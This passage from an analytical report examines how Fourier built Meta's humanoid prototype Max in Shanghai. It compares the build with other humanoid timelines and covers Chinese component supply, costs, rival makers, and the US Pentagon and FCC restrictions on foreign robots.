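Bosworth described the humanoid as Muse's physical embodiment, according to a Chinese-language report by TMTPost, which means the agent could also do practical tasks in the home. Muse could already order groceries, and with a body it could put them away, which would require recognising the food and deciding to put the ice cream in the freezer first. Muse would work as a layer above the robot foundation model, a role in which a language model needs no information about the robot's joints.

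This also helps explain why the requirements for Max concern listening, eye contact and facial expression far more than chores. If the robot is meant to give Muse a face, people have to be able to talk to it.

Nobody has reported that Muse ran on Max at the August summit. *Meta is already working on its second-gen humanoid robot* (Pal, 2026) describes Meta as still exploring how to bring Muse into homes, with a household launch far off. A robot's mistakes can also do more harm than a software agent's. A customer can return jam that an agent ordered by mistake, but a robot that drops the jar leaves broken glass on the floor.

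### Hiring in Shanghai and Shenzhen

Meta's job advertisements in China suggest a longer-term interest in hardware than its public remarks do. According to 快科技, Meta sought a supplier engineer in Shanghai in September 2026 to help move robots from prototypes to large-scale production. Supplier engineers typically visit component factories, test samples and work out why a batch of parts has failed. In Shenzhen, Meta advertised for a technical project manager and a product designer. Liu and Tao report that the designer would work for Robotics Studio on everything from early design to mass production.

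The mention of mass production in the job advertisements can be consistent with Meta's statement that it has no current plan to sell the prototypes. Companies often list the full product cycle in such advertisements, and an engineer who knows what a factory can make cheaply is useful from the start of design. A few positions also don't amount to a manufacturing operation. Meta has long made headsets and glasses with outside partners, and it would need a small team near the suppliers to do the same with robots.

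The advertisements suggest that Meta intends to learn to do the work Fourier did for it. With its own people in Shanghai and Shenzhen, Meta could choose reducers and motors itself and check Fourier's prices. Meta advertised the Shanghai post in the same month that work on Max 2 began, so it was apparently preparing to depend less on Fourier while still working with the company.

### Who supplied which part of Max

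Neither company has published how they divide the work. In the table, "reported" marks what a company or The Information's sources described, and "inferred" marks what follows from other facts about the two companies.

| Part of Max | Fourier | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Joints and frame | Hardware and know-how from its earlier humanoids (reported) | No contribution known |
| Size and proportions | Changed its existing design with Meta (reported) | Probably chose a smaller robot for homes (inferred) |
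| Head, screen and cameras | Probably built them (inferred) | Set targets for hearing, gestures and eye contact (reported) |
| Hands | Probably built them (inferred) | Share of the design unknown |
| Onboard computer | Already offered Nvidia's Thor in GR-3 (reported) | Whether Meta asked for it is unknown |
| Balance and motion control | Probably the starting point (inferred) | Share unknown |
| Speech and conversation | Could have adapted GR-3's software (inferred) | Probably its own models (inferred) |
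| Choice of actions | No contribution known | Probably its own models, eventually Muse (inferred) |
| Parts and assembly | Shanghai factory (reported) and its usual suppliers (inferred) | Sent a vice president and engineers (reported) |

Balance and motion control is the entry that matters most to the partnership's value. Meta had people who could write such software, including Kim and the team from ARI. But the ARI team had joined only about a month before work on Max seems to have begun, and a controller for an unfamiliar body takes time to train and test. With three months available, the sensible choice was to adapt the software that already kept Fourier's robots standing. Max 2, with its new torso and stair climbing, would give Meta's engineers a better opportunity to replace Fourier's software.

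## How long humanoid prototypes take to build

It is hard to tell whether three months is fast for a humanoid robot because companies measure build times differently. Some count from their founding and others from a public announcement, and the end point can be the robot's first step or the day it goes on sale. The table gives the start and end points for Max and seven other projects.

| Robot | Start | End | Time | Kind of project |
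|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier GR-1 | Project begins, 2019 | Prototype walks untethered, 2022 | About 3 years | New design |
| Tesla Bumble C | Concept announced, August 2021 | Prototype built, early 2022 | About 6 months | New body, joints partly bought in |
| Tesla Optimus | Concept announced, August 2021 | Shown but not yet walking, September 2022 | Over 13 months | New design |
| Figure 01 | Company begins, 2022 | First steps, May 2023 | Under 12 months | New design |
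| Agibot A1 | Company begins, February 2023 | Public launch, August 2023 | 6 months | New design |
| Unitree H1 | Early 2023 | Public launch, August 2023 | 6 months | New body, drive technology from robot dogs |
| Unitree "Superman" | Around spring 2026 | Jump demonstration, August 2026 | Over 3 months | Probably an adaptation |
| Max | Around late May 2026 | Shown to Meta staff, late August 2026 | About 3 months | Adaptation |

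Max took half as long as the fastest new design and about as long as the other recent adaptation.

Fourier's own first humanoid, GR-1, took the longest, at about four years from the start of the project to launch. Fourier's published history dates the start to 2019, as did China Daily in 2023. Another page, on Fourier's laboratory, counts from a 2020 two-legged prototype, which would shorten the total by a year. Xu (2023) reported in *China's Fourier Intelligence Debuts General-Purpose Humanoid Robot at World AI Conference* that the company unveiled GR-1 on 6 July 2023. Fourier had earlier work to build on, since GR-1 shares many mechanical features with the company's exoskeletons, according to Oitzman.

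Figure, a Californian start-up, had no earlier machine to draw on. According to Intel Capital (2023), one of its investors, Figure's robot took its first steps less than a year after the company began. Intel Capital called this "one of the quickest turnarounds in humanoid history". Figure had about 50 employees at the time. Oitzman (2023) reports in *Figure 01 humanoid takes first public steps* that the robot's first public walk, in October 2023, came after a little over 12 months of development.

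The claim about quick turnarounds was out of date within weeks. Jiemian's *Former Huawei 'boy genius' launches walking, talking robot* reports that AgiBot developed its A1 in six months, and the dates in AgiBot's *Who We Are* match. Those dates start from the company's founding, though, and its experienced founders may have had drawings before then. AgiBot calls the A1 a prototype and needed another year to launch robots it could sell.

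Unitree describes its H1 as a "half-a-year achievement". The company had already developed leg mechanics and drive systems for its robot dogs, according to Wevolver's *Meet the Unitree H1* (2023). H1 is 1.8 metres tall and weighs about 47 kilograms, which makes it much taller than Max but nearly the same weight. It took twice as long to build as Max, but Unitree had no earlier humanoid to modify.

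### The fair comparison

Tesla came close to running a controlled experiment when it built two humanoids in parallel and showed both on the same evening in 2022. One, called Bumble C, walked across the stage. It used "semi off-the-shelf actuators", according to L0rdCha0s's *Tesla AI Day 2022 Transcription with Whisper*, a machine-made transcript of the event. The other had actuators, a battery and a control system that Tesla had designed itself. It could move its arms and hands but was not ready to walk, although Tesla expected it to walk within weeks.

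Tesla built both robots from one budget, and the obvious difference between them was how much of the machinery was new. A Tesla engineer told the audience that the team had Bumble C within six months. According to TechSpot's *Tesla's AI Day delivers a real Optimus prototype and more FSD updates* (2022), those six months began when the concept was announced. IEEE Spectrum's *For Better or Worse, Tesla Bot Is Exactly What We Expected* (2022) puts the work at "something like eight months" and calls the pace "nuts", though the article is otherwise critical of Tesla.

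Max is more comparable to Bumble C than to the robot that had new joints, though Fourier started with more than Tesla did. Tesla's engineers had to design a frame around the joints they bought and then get an unfamiliar machine to balance. Fourier had three generations of its own humanoids, with frames, wiring and balance software that already worked together. Max's three months are therefore not directly comparable to GR-1's three years, because Fourier could adapt existing work for Max but had to develop GR-1 from scratch.

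The closest match is a Unitree robot nicknamed "Superman", which can jump two metres high. Unitree said it had spent over three months on the robot and still had many improvements to make, according to Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026). The robot uses upgraded motors that Unitree designed itself. Unitree has not said how much of the rest came from its earlier humanoids, but with several to build on, it is unlikely to have designed a new one from scratch in that time. High-powered jumping probably strains the joints more than anything Meta asked of Max, but Max needed a new head and a customer's approval. On this evidence, three months is fast for an adaptation, but at least one of Fourier's rivals can work at the same pace.

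Fourier launched GR-2 about 14 months after GR-1, and GR-3 about 11 months after that. A robot for sale needs manuals, spare parts and far more testing than a prototype, so the engineering took less time than these gaps. Still, the gaps suggest that building Max was a smaller job than developing a new generation.

The older build times also look misleadingly long because robots used to take much longer to learn to walk. In an April 2024 interview that ChinaTalk reproduced in *Unitree CEO on China's Robot Revolution*, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said AI had cut the learning time from one or two years to a month. Most of the saving comes from simulation. A computer running 4,000 copies of a robot at once, each at normal speed, collects almost 11 years of practice in a day. Tech Buzz China found that by spring 2026 the Shenzhen company EngineAI needed less than 10 hours of computing to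 teach a robot a cartwheel from videos.

If Fourier spent a year and a half of GR-1's first three years on walking, the same project might have taken about 19 months with 2026 methods. Some of the difference between GR-1 and Max comes from improvements in methods between 2019 and 2026, which have helped every competent robot maker.

The build times also end at different milestones. Figure counted the time to its robot's first step, while Tesla's engineers said their robot had never walked without a tether before it went on stage. Max's three months ended when Meta's staff saw it make facial expressions and pick things up. If Max could barely walk by then, building it in three months was less impressive than it sounds.

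### What sets the pace

Most of the time in a hardware project goes into repeating the same steps. For example, an engineer draws the bracket that joins a robot's head to its neck, checks on a computer that it is strong enough and sends the drawing to a workshop, where a machine cuts the part from a block of aluminium. Technicians then bolt it on. When the robot looks quickly to the left, its head wobbles for half a second, which blurs the camera image. The engineer thickens the bracket and the steps begin again. The thicker version may block a cable, in which case they have to be repeated once more.

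The delivery time for parts can easily affect build time more than the work itself. The following example uses invented but plausible numbers for five rounds of redesign.

| Step | Parts arrive in 4 days | Parts arrive in 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign | 3 days | 3 days |
| Wait for parts | 4 days | 28 days |
| Assembly | 2 days | 2 days |
| Testing | 3 days | 3 days |
| One round | 12 days | 36 days |
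| Five rounds | 60 days | 180 days |

The engineers do the same 40 days of work in both cases. If parts arrive quickly, they finish in two months, with a month to spare in a three-month project. If parts arrive slowly, the work takes six months, and they would have completed only two rounds by the three-month deadline. The robot they showed then would have a head that wobbled less but perhaps still hit its cable.

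Real projects are less orderly. Engineers can order brackets in three thicknesses at once and keep the best, or work on the hands while they wait for the head. Software changes need no parts. These methods help the slow project most because it spends the most time waiting for parts.

Paying for air couriers also saves time. If a Chinese workshop makes the part in four days and a courier takes another four to reach California, a round lasts 16 days and five rounds take 80 days. Meta could afford the shipping, so distance alone doesn't explain much, at least for simple metal parts. Working in Shanghai helps more because an engineer can visit the workshop, find out why a part is difficult to make and change the drawing that afternoon, which can remove a round altogether.

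Local suppliers do much less to speed up a new actuator, because testing it takes just as long when they are nearby. A walking robot bends each knee about once a second, so a test of a million bends takes almost 12 days even if the rig runs day and night. If each of the five rounds included this test, the quick project would take 120 days instead of 60. A company that keeps its existing actuators avoids the extra 60 days and the weeks it takes to make new motors and gears. Fourier's tested joints may therefore have saved as much time as Shanghai's suppliers did.

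A robot maker can also get parts quickly without owning the factories that make them. According to Tech Buzz China, EngineAI designs and assembles its own joints but pays other companies to make some of the components, such as servo motors. About three-quarters of its staff are engineers. Most of the Chinese makers in the same account offer both a small and a large humanoid, so changing a robot's size is fairly routine for them.

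### Which parts come from China

Meta said that some parts are hard to get in the United States but did not name them. The difficulty varies a lot from one component to another.

China is strongest in magnets and motors. Every electric motor in a robot's joints contains high-strength magnets, which need rare earths, a group of metals whose supply China dominates. MERICS cites an estimate by the investment bank Morgan Stanley that China controls 63% of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid components. This is a share of companies, not of the parts in a typical robot or their value.

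Reducers are a closer contest. Liu and Tao, writing in the state-run Global Times, quote the analyst Chen Jing as saying that China makes a high proportion of its own motors, reducers and sensors. The newspaper has an interest in presenting Chinese industry as indispensable, and a high share of domestic parts in Chinese robots wouldn't establish that Chinese reducers are the best. A Chinese industry ranking that MERICS cites gives Japan an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C for motors, reducers, screws and sensors taken together. A company in California would thus have reason to buy abroad, but it could buy many of these parts from Japan or Germany.

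Precision screws are China's clearest mechanical weakness. A ball screw turns a motor's rotation into a straight push, and small steel balls rolling in its thread reduce friction. Some humanoids use them to drive their legs. According to MERICS, Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK provide 90% of the special ball screws that robots need for precise positioning. This weakness matters less for a robot whose joints all rotate directly, and it is not known whether Max contains ball screws.

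China has a wide choice of robot hands at many prices, which suits a team that wants to try several quickly, but the best hand for a given job may come from elsewhere. The Chinese company Linkerbot makes only hands, and EngineAI fits other companies' hands to its robots when a customer's task requires it. But China Daily's *Nvidia to partner with Unitree Robotics on robotics system* (2026) reports that Nvidia and Unitree used hands from Sharpa, a Singapore company, for the research robot they put together in June 2026. American companies also rank ahead of Chinese ones in robot hands in the ranking that MERICS cites.

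The AI computer, Nvidia's Jetson Thor, is American, so choosing a Shanghai company did not make it easier to get. MERICS reports that Unitree, Agibot, UBTech, EngineAI and Galbot were among the first companies to receive one.

### What Chinese parts save

Estimates of the cost advantage range from modest to enormous, mainly because they compare different things. Morgan Stanley's figure is at the low end. Chinese humanoids are at least 20% cheaper than foreign ones on average, and the use of more local parts is one of the causes, according to Chan (2026), in *China builds 85% of the world's humanoids robots for cheap at scale*, an Associated Press report. The bank puts the average price in 2025 at $46,000. If a Chinese robot cost that much, a foreign equivalent at the 20% difference would cost:

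$46,000 ÷ 0.8 = $57,500

The saving is $11,500 a robot, and parts would account for only some of it. The total is less than an American engineer's salary for a handful of prototypes, but it would be $11.5 billion for a million household robots.

MERICS finds a much larger price gap and says Unitree can sell at less than half the price of international competitors. It lists Unitree's G1 at about €11,650, Tesla's Optimus at €25,800 and Boston Dynamics' Atlas at more than €120,000. But the G1 is only about 1.3 metres tall and has smaller motors and less metal than the other two, so the comparison overstates Unitree's price advantage.

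The research firm SemiAnalysis took a more direct approach and went through the G1's design to estimate what its parts cost. It concluded that Unitree keeps 67% of a $27,300 price as gross margin, the share left after the cost of making the robot. That leaves:

$27,300 × (1 − 0.67) ≈ $9,000

This price is more than twice the one MERICS gives, presumably because Unitree sells several versions of the G1 and charges more for the laboratory ones. The $9,000 estimate covers parts and assembly. Its accuracy depends on whether SemiAnalysis identified the components correctly and whether Unitree pays ordinary prices for them. Unitree makes many of its own parts in large numbers, so Fourier's costs for a few machines of Max's size were certainly much higher.

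Even so, the estimate shows that the American computer makes up a large part of the total cost. Thor launched in August 2025 at 25,000 yuan, or about $3,500, according to a Chinese article that MERICS cites. That is more than a third of the estimated cost of a whole G1. As Chinese suppliers make motors and gears cheaper, Nvidia's share of the cost of a robot like Max will grow unless the computer gets cheaper too.

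### How many humanoids China makes

China produced 12,800 humanoids in 2025, according to MERICS, or about 90% of a world total that this implies was about 14,200. Chan reports that Omdia counted more than 13,000 shipments worldwide and that Barclays put China's share at around 85%. Together, those two figures would give China about 11,000 robots, roughly 1,800 fewer than the MERICS figure.

The figures probably differ partly because they measure different things. MERICS describes its number as production, but it cites news reports about shipments. A factory can make a robot in December and ship it in January, or keep it for its own training centre and never ship it. Researchers also have to decide whether a machine with arms and a wheeled base counts as a humanoid, and they depend on what the makers tell them. Morgan Stanley expects sales in China to more than double to about 28,000 in 2026,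 which puts its 2025 figure below 14,000. All the counts are of the same order of magnitude and show China in the lead.

The humanoid industry is tiny. China makes 556,000 industrial robots a year, about 43 for every humanoid. Its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology counted more than 140 humanoid makers and over 330 models in 2025, so the average model sold fewer than 40 units. At these volumes, few component factories could survive on humanoid orders alone. They can supply robot makers quickly because they already make similar parts for cars and electronics, and they would keep making those parts if the humanoid market collapsed.

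Production can grow fast once a design is settled. Agibot needed more than two years to build up the capacity for its first 5,000 robots but only six months to go from there to 15,000, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Agibot's head of supply chain gave much of the credit to new suppliers with experience of large-scale manufacturing. Building Max in three months was a different achievement, because a prototype needs suppliers who can make a single unusual part within days rather than ten thousand identical ones. Shanghai has both kinds of supplier, but Meta has so far used only the kind that makes prototype parts.

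### Robots that are quicker to build than to use

The founder of UBTech, one of China's leading humanoid makers, has said that humanoids in factories are only half as efficient as people. He sells such robots, so he has little reason to understate what they can do. The effect on a buyer's sums is severe. MERICS cites a calculation by the Chinese broker Guotai Securities that a factory humanoid becomes worthwhile at 160,000 yuan, because it would replace a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year and pay for itself in two years:

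years to pay back = price ÷ (worker's yearly cost × robot's output compared with the worker's)

Most Chinese humanoids cost between 300,000 and 500,000 yuan. At 300,000 yuan, a robot as productive as a person would take almost four years to pay for itself. One that is half as productive would take seven and a half years, by which time it would probably have worn out. Working a second shift each day would halve these times, but the estimates exclude the cost of repairs, electricity and a technician to pick the robot up when it falls.

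Many buyers so far have bought humanoids for reasons other than productivity. Morgan Stanley told the Associated Press that state-owned enterprises placed a large share of the 2 billion yuan of Chinese orders in 2025. Tech Buzz China visited Chinese makers and found companies selling dozens or hundreds of humanoids to government-backed laboratories or to factories owned by their investors. Chibo Tang of the venture capital firm Gobi Partners said the makers could not really move to mass production without more demand.

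American laboratories are another source of orders. *Silicon Valley summit offers rare insight into humanoid robots* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Unitree's robots were the most common humanoids at a California conference in December 2025, partly because researchers there buy the cheap model to test their own software. Meta is a similar customer, though much richer and with more demanding requirements. Because the market has too many makers and too few buyers, most of the other 140 companies would probably have welcomed Meta as well.

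Homes are harder for robots than factories. Chan describes a cleaning service in Beijing that sends out a robot with mechanical arms and hands. It can arrange shoes, fold clothes and change rubbish bags, but a human cleaner comes with it. One customer was amazed to see the robot sort the shoes at the door, but found it slow and "a bit too big" for a small home. Max's size would help with the second complaint, but not with the slowness.

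Teaching a robot each new chore has been slow too. Tech Buzz China heard at a training centre in Liuzhou in April 2026 that each task took 200 to 300 hours of human demonstration, much of it unusable. That figure may fall, since Nvidia's GR00T 2 needed less than three minutes of recordings per task, though not on a factory floor. Results like Nvidia's also make it harder to defend the robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks's flat prediction, in September 2025, that today's humanoids would not learn dexterity however much money investors spent on training them.

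Humanoid makers are still cautious. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from 'ChatGPT moment'* that Wang said humanoids might be years away from their "ChatGPT moment". He said this in August 2026, in the week Unitree's shares rose 460% on their stock-market debut. IEEE Spectrum had made a similar point about Tesla's prototype four years earlier: "The hard part is not building a robot". Getting it to do something useful was harder, and Tesla had made little progress on that in its eight months of quick work.

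If Wang is right, the months Meta saved in Shanghai will have little effect on when anyone can buy a household robot. They could still be worth paying for, because Meta's engineers need a robot to test and train their models on. One that arrives in August instead of the following spring gives them more than half a year of extra testing and training, even if it is clumsy and Max 2 soon replaces it.

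## The partners Meta did not choose

In February 2025, fifteen months before work on Max seems to have begun, Bloomberg reported that Meta had started discussing its robotics plan with two other robot makers, Unitree and Figure. The story, available in full in The Edge Malaysia as *Meta plans major investment into AI-powered humanoid robots* (2025), relied on unnamed people who knew the plan.

At that stage Meta mainly wanted to do for robots what Android does for phones, so the talks don't show that it asked either company to build a robot for it. But the same people said that Meta would make some of its own hardware, buy off-the-shelf components and work with existing manufacturers as soon as it could. It needed prototypes for testing, even if it never sold a robot itself. Max fits this description well, but neither company in the story built it.

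No agreement with Unitree or Figure has become public, and nobody involved has explained what happened. Meta hoped to make its Llama language models a foundation for robotics, but Figure had just ended a partnership with OpenAI, saying that such models were now a commodity, as The Decoder noted. Figure was therefore unlikely to adopt Meta's models, which may explain the lack of an agreement. Unitree, by contrast, sells robots to anyone who wants to program them. Meta could have bought some without an agreement, so the lack of an announcement may mean very little.

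### Five makers compared

Fourier was a small manufacturer next to its main Chinese rivals. Ngo (2026), in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*, reports that Omdia put Agibot first with 5,168 humanoids, followed by Unitree and UBTech. Fortune (2026), also citing Omdia, gives Unitree more than 5,000, and Figure and Tesla a few hundred or less each. Lucia reports Fourier's sixth place without a number, but the other figures set a ceiling. Of roughly 13,000 robots worldwide, Agibot and Unitree leave about 2,800 for everyone else. The companies in third, fourth and fifth place each shipped at least as many as Fourier, so Fourier had at most a quarter of the remainder:

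(13,000 − 5,168 − 5,000) ÷ 4 ≈ 700

Agibot shipped that many in about seven weeks.

Fourier looks even smaller in a rival count by the research firm IDC. *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026) reports that IDC counted almost 18,000 shipments and sorted 15 Chinese makers into groups by the number they shipped. The lowest group was for companies that had shipped more than 100 robots, and Fourier is in none of the groups. Either the article left Fourier out or IDC thinks it shipped no more than about 100. In the second case, Omdia ranked Fourier much too high at sixth.

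According to Liu and Tao, Chen Jing credits Fourier with proven expertise in mass production. By these numbers, Agibot and Unitree have far more of it, so it is a weak reason for choosing Fourier over them. Chen was comparing Fourier with American companies, where the argument is stronger.

The table adds Apptronik, a Texas company, as a second American maker. The sizes and features come from the makers' own descriptions. The prices for Fourier and Agibot are inferred from the usual range for Chinese humanoids.

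| | Fourier | Unitree | Agibot | Figure | Apptronik |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | GR-3: 165 cm, 71 kg | G1: about 130 cm; H2 Plus: about 180 cm, 68 kg | X2: about 130 cm; A2: about 170 cm | Figure 03: about 170 cm, 61 kg | Apollo: about 170 cm, 73 kg |
| Hands | 6 or 12 degrees of freedom each | H2 Plus: 22 each, made by Sharpa | Several types, from a unit it has spun off | Its own, five-fingered | Five-fingered |
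| Interaction | Animated face, four microphones, touch sensors | H2 Plus: microphones and speakers | A2 receives and guides visitors | Speech, soft covering | Displays on head and chest |
| Outside software | Partners supply AI | Separate computer for customers' programs | Nvidia tests GR00T on its Genie-1 | Uses its own AI | Runs Google DeepMind's AI |
| Custom body | Max; reportedly samples for AWS | H2 Plus, one design for many buyers | None known | None known | None known |
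| Price | Probably 300,000–500,000 yuan | G1: from about €11,650 | Full size: probably 300,000–500,000 yuan | Mostly pilot projects | Mostly pilot projects |
| 2025 shipments | At most about 700 | Over 5,000 | 5,168 | A few hundred or less (Omdia); tens (IDC) | Tens (IDC) |

None of these robots is Max's size. Unitree and Agibot each offer a small humanoid and a large one, but nothing around 150 centimetres, and the American robots are all taller. Fourier had no full-size model of that height either. Whichever company Meta picked would have had to change the proportions of an existing body, so its willingness to do custom work mattered more than the models it already sold.

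Among American companies, Apptronik is in the position most like Fourier's, because it provides a body for another company's AI. That company is Google, which also invested in Apptronik in 2025. If Meta had chosen Apptronik, it would have been testing its household robot with a competitor's partner.

Fourier had a commercial reason to welcome custom work. According to Sacra's *Unitree's Developer Kits Squeeze Fourier*, a laboratory can buy a ready-made Unitree humanoid for a little over $10,000 and join a large community of developers who use it. Fourier therefore can't charge much for a standard research robot unless it offers something extra, such as better support or its links to rehabilitation. A robot built to Meta's requirements doesn't face this price competition, because Unitree doesn't sell an equivalent.

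### A ready-made body from Unitree

On 1 June 2026, at about the time work on Max seems to have started, Nvidia announced a reference humanoid for its GR00T software, a complete machine that a laboratory can buy instead of choosing and connecting the parts itself. Its body is Unitree's H2 Plus, which has 31 degrees of freedom. Sharpa's hands add 22 each, one fewer than the number Bosworth had called unnecessary, for a total of 75.

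The robot's arms have a rated load of 7 kilograms and can briefly manage 15. It has a wide-angle camera in its head and cameras at the wrists, which can capture an object when the robot's hand blocks the view from above. The battery lasts about three hours. The main computer is a Jetson Thor, as in Max. Unitree also lists two Intel processors, one for the robot's functions and one for the customer's programs, so a crash in a researcher's experimental code need not stop the software that keeps the robot standing.

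On paper the H2 Plus is better than Max for research on chores. Stanford and ETH Zurich plan to use it, so Meta's researchers could have run other laboratories' code and compared results on the same machine. Customers also keep control of their robot and training data, which Meta would surely have insisted on.

But the H2 Plus would have arrived too late, because Meta had Max to show in August. CGTN's *Unitree and Nvidia unveil H2 Plus humanoid robot reference design* (2026) reports that Unitree's marketing director, Huang Jiawei, expected to launch the H2 Plus in the second half of 2026, and Nvidia's announcement narrows this to late in the year.

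The H2 Plus is also poorly suited to a living room. If its centre of mass is halfway up, it would hit the floor with about 600 joules of energy in a fall, compared with 350 for Max. Nvidia's feature list includes microphones and speakers but no screen for facial expressions.

Meta could have avoided the wait by buying one of Unitree's existing humanoids and fitting its own computer and hands. For a company that only needed a body to test AI on, this would have been cheaper than a custom robot and probably faster. But Meta evidently wanted to experiment with the body as well, including how tall a household robot should be and what kind of face it should have, and Unitree's standard products were little help with those questions.

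### Unitree on the Pentagon's list

On 8 June 2026 the US Department of Defense added Unitree to its 1260H list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. This broad category includes companies that the department believes contribute to China's defence industry through civilian technology. Neither Fourier nor Agibot is among the 65 additions listed in WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), a law firm's note to clients.

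The listing restricts the Pentagon but does not stop private companies such as Meta from working with Unitree. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts with listed companies, and from June 2027 it may not buy their products through other suppliers, except as components of a larger product. The Wire China (2026) notes that American universities, police departments and the US military have regularly bought Unitree's robots.

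A close partnership would still have become more awkward. The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* (2026) points out that American firms now have to weigh this risk in every transaction with a listed company. Morrison Foerster (2026), another law firm, advises defence contractors to check that they buy nothing from listed companies. This advice is relevant to Meta because it has worked with the defence company Anduril on headsets for American soldiers since 2025. Politicians could also easily attack Meta for working with a listed company on a consumer robot that has cameras and microphones.

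But it is doubtful that the listing decided Meta's choice, because work on Max had probably begun by 8 June, and Meta must have chosen Fourier before then. An earlier warning came in February, when the Pentagon published an updated list and withdrew it without explanation. WilmerHale describes that version as substantially similar to the June list, which suggests that Unitree was on it. But The Wire China counts only 154 companies in the February version, while the June list has 188, so Unitree could have been added later.

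If Unitree was on the February list, Meta and Nvidia both had about three months' notice. Nvidia still announced the H2 Plus a week before the listing. The risk may have deterred Meta from choosing Unitree, but it can't explain why Meta passed over Agibot.

### Gentle robots or a willing supplier

Some Chinese commentators argue that Fourier's gentle robots, designed to work close to people, suited a home project better than Figure's. Lucia makes a milder version of this argument, pointing to Fourier's interest in rehabilitation, care and public services without mentioning Figure.

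Fourier's hospital machines and the padded, touch-sensitive GR-3 partly support the argument. Meta was thinking about physical contact as early as February 2025, when Bloomberg's sources said it would develop safety tools for dangers such as a person's hand getting caught in an actuator. An experienced maker of hospital machines would be useful for that work, although the sources described the tools as Meta's own.

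The comparison with Figure is out of date, though. It fits Figure's earlier trials in a BMW factory, but in October 2025 the company launched Figure 03 with foam and soft fabric over its body and presented it as a robot for the home. 1X, another American maker, went further with NEO, a soft household robot that weighs only about 30 kilograms, much less than Max. If gentleness had decided the choice, at least one American candidate would have looked as good as Fourier. The claim is also about how hard each robot presses against a person it bumps into, and no one has published a test of that for the GR-3 and Figure 03.

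Figure and 1X were unsuitable for a simpler reason: both develop their own AI and want to sell complete robots.

Fourier's willingness to build what a client asked for is a stronger explanation. The best evidence is Max itself, along with the samples Fourier reportedly made for AWS. Fourier had a motive to take such work because it was reportedly short of money and Unitree's prices were low. Unlike gentleness, willingness also explains how Meta got a robot of a size that Fourier did not already offer.

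Still, Fourier may not have been the only willing company. There is no report that Meta asked Unitree or Agibot for a custom body, or that either refused. Unitree combined its H2 with Nvidia's computer and Sharpa's hands, but for a single design it could sell to many laboratories. Chen describes Chinese robot makers in general as potential partners for American AI companies in contract manufacturing and joint research.

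Meta may have passed over Unitree because it could expect more attention from Fourier. In June 2026 Unitree was preparing a $7 billion stock-market flotation, according to The Next Web, and it had shipped around 100 humanoids a week in 2025. A customer who wanted a few machines with a different head would have had to compete for its engineers' time, whereas Fourier had far fewer orders to fill.

Agibot is the hardest to explain. Like Fourier, it is based in Shanghai and has access to the same suppliers, and it shipped at least seven times as many humanoids as Fourier in 2025. Nvidia's experiments with Agibot's robots are more recent than those with Fourier's, and Agibot's A2 already receives visitors, which requires some skill at dealing with people. But Agibot trains its own robot foundation models, so Meta may have seen it as a competitor. Or Meta may have met Fourier first, liked its engineers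 and never asked Agibot for an offer.

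## Government limits on the project

On 28 July 2026, while Meta and Fourier were apparently still building Max, the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. Meta would need an exemption from the Pentagon to sell Americans a household robot built in Shanghai. The same rule would have applied if Meta had chosen Agibot or Unitree. China also has its own limits, which it had used against Meta a few months earlier.

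### How a radio regulator came to ban robots

The FCC can keep a robot out of the United States because almost every electronic device gives off some radio energy, by design or not. Most devices need FCC authorization before anyone may import, advertise or sell them there, and equipment on the Covered List can't get it.

A 2019 law requires the FCC to list equipment that national security officials judge an unacceptable risk, and the FCC can't add anything without such a judgement. A group of agencies convened by the White House sent its judgement on the robots on 27 July, and an FCC bureau acted on it the next day, according to the FCC's public notice (2026).

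The agencies said that dependence on foreign robots is a supply chain weakness that could disrupt the economy and national security, and that a networked robot could let an outsider spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer" the machine. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a law firm's note that doesn't mention Fourier, lists the incidents behind the second concern. In early 2026 a flaw gave outsiders access to thousands of household robots, including their live video, sound and maps of people's homes. An attack reported in September 2025 could take over a Unitree robot and then search for others nearby. An April 2025 report described a possible built-in back door in four-legged robots.

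The rule covers only robots that meet every part of its definition, and Max almost certainly does. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) gives the full definition.

| Condition | Max |
|---|---|
| Moves on the ground | Has legs |
| Works at a distance from its operator, using commands or sensor data | Presumably, as a household robot |
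| Weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any dock | About 48 kg |
| Has a sensor that perceives its surroundings | Cameras |
| Has a wired or wireless connection of at least 200 kilobits a second | Not reported, but Muse would probably need one |
| Uses software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote operation | Yes |

A robot would still meet the definition if its AI ran in a data centre, because software that runs remotely counts too. Replacing its Wi-Fi with a cable would not exempt it either.

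The definition leaves out cars, trains, drones, underwater vehicles, many medical devices and fixed industrial arms. Fourier's exoskeletons for patients may therefore be exempt, but GR-3 would be covered. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are covered if they are heavy enough and meet the other conditions.

The ban applies to new models. According to an FCC (2026) fact sheet, shops may still import and sell models the agency has already authorized, owners may keep using their robots, and the rule doesn't restrict purchases by the federal government. An FCC (2026) waiver also lets makers of authorized robots keep sending software updates until at least 1 January 2029. Hardware changes need separate permission. According to *Covered List Roundup*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, the FCC granted the first such permission for a robot that month.

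Protection depends on the date of authorization, so a robot that was only in development on 28 July gets none. This could also affect Unitree's H2 Plus, which was due out later in the year. Unless it was authorized by 28 July, American laboratories would have to wait for an exemption to buy one.

### When a robot built in America is still foreign

"Foreign-produced" has an exact meaning here, which the agencies borrowed from the Buy American rules for government purchasing. A robot escapes the ban if it is a "domestic end product". Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains the two conditions. The maker must manufacture the robot in the United States, and this share must be above 65%:

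domestic share = cost of American components ÷ cost of all components

The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Sidley cites the regulation itself for this figure, while K&L Gates gives 70%, based on the FCC's FAQ.

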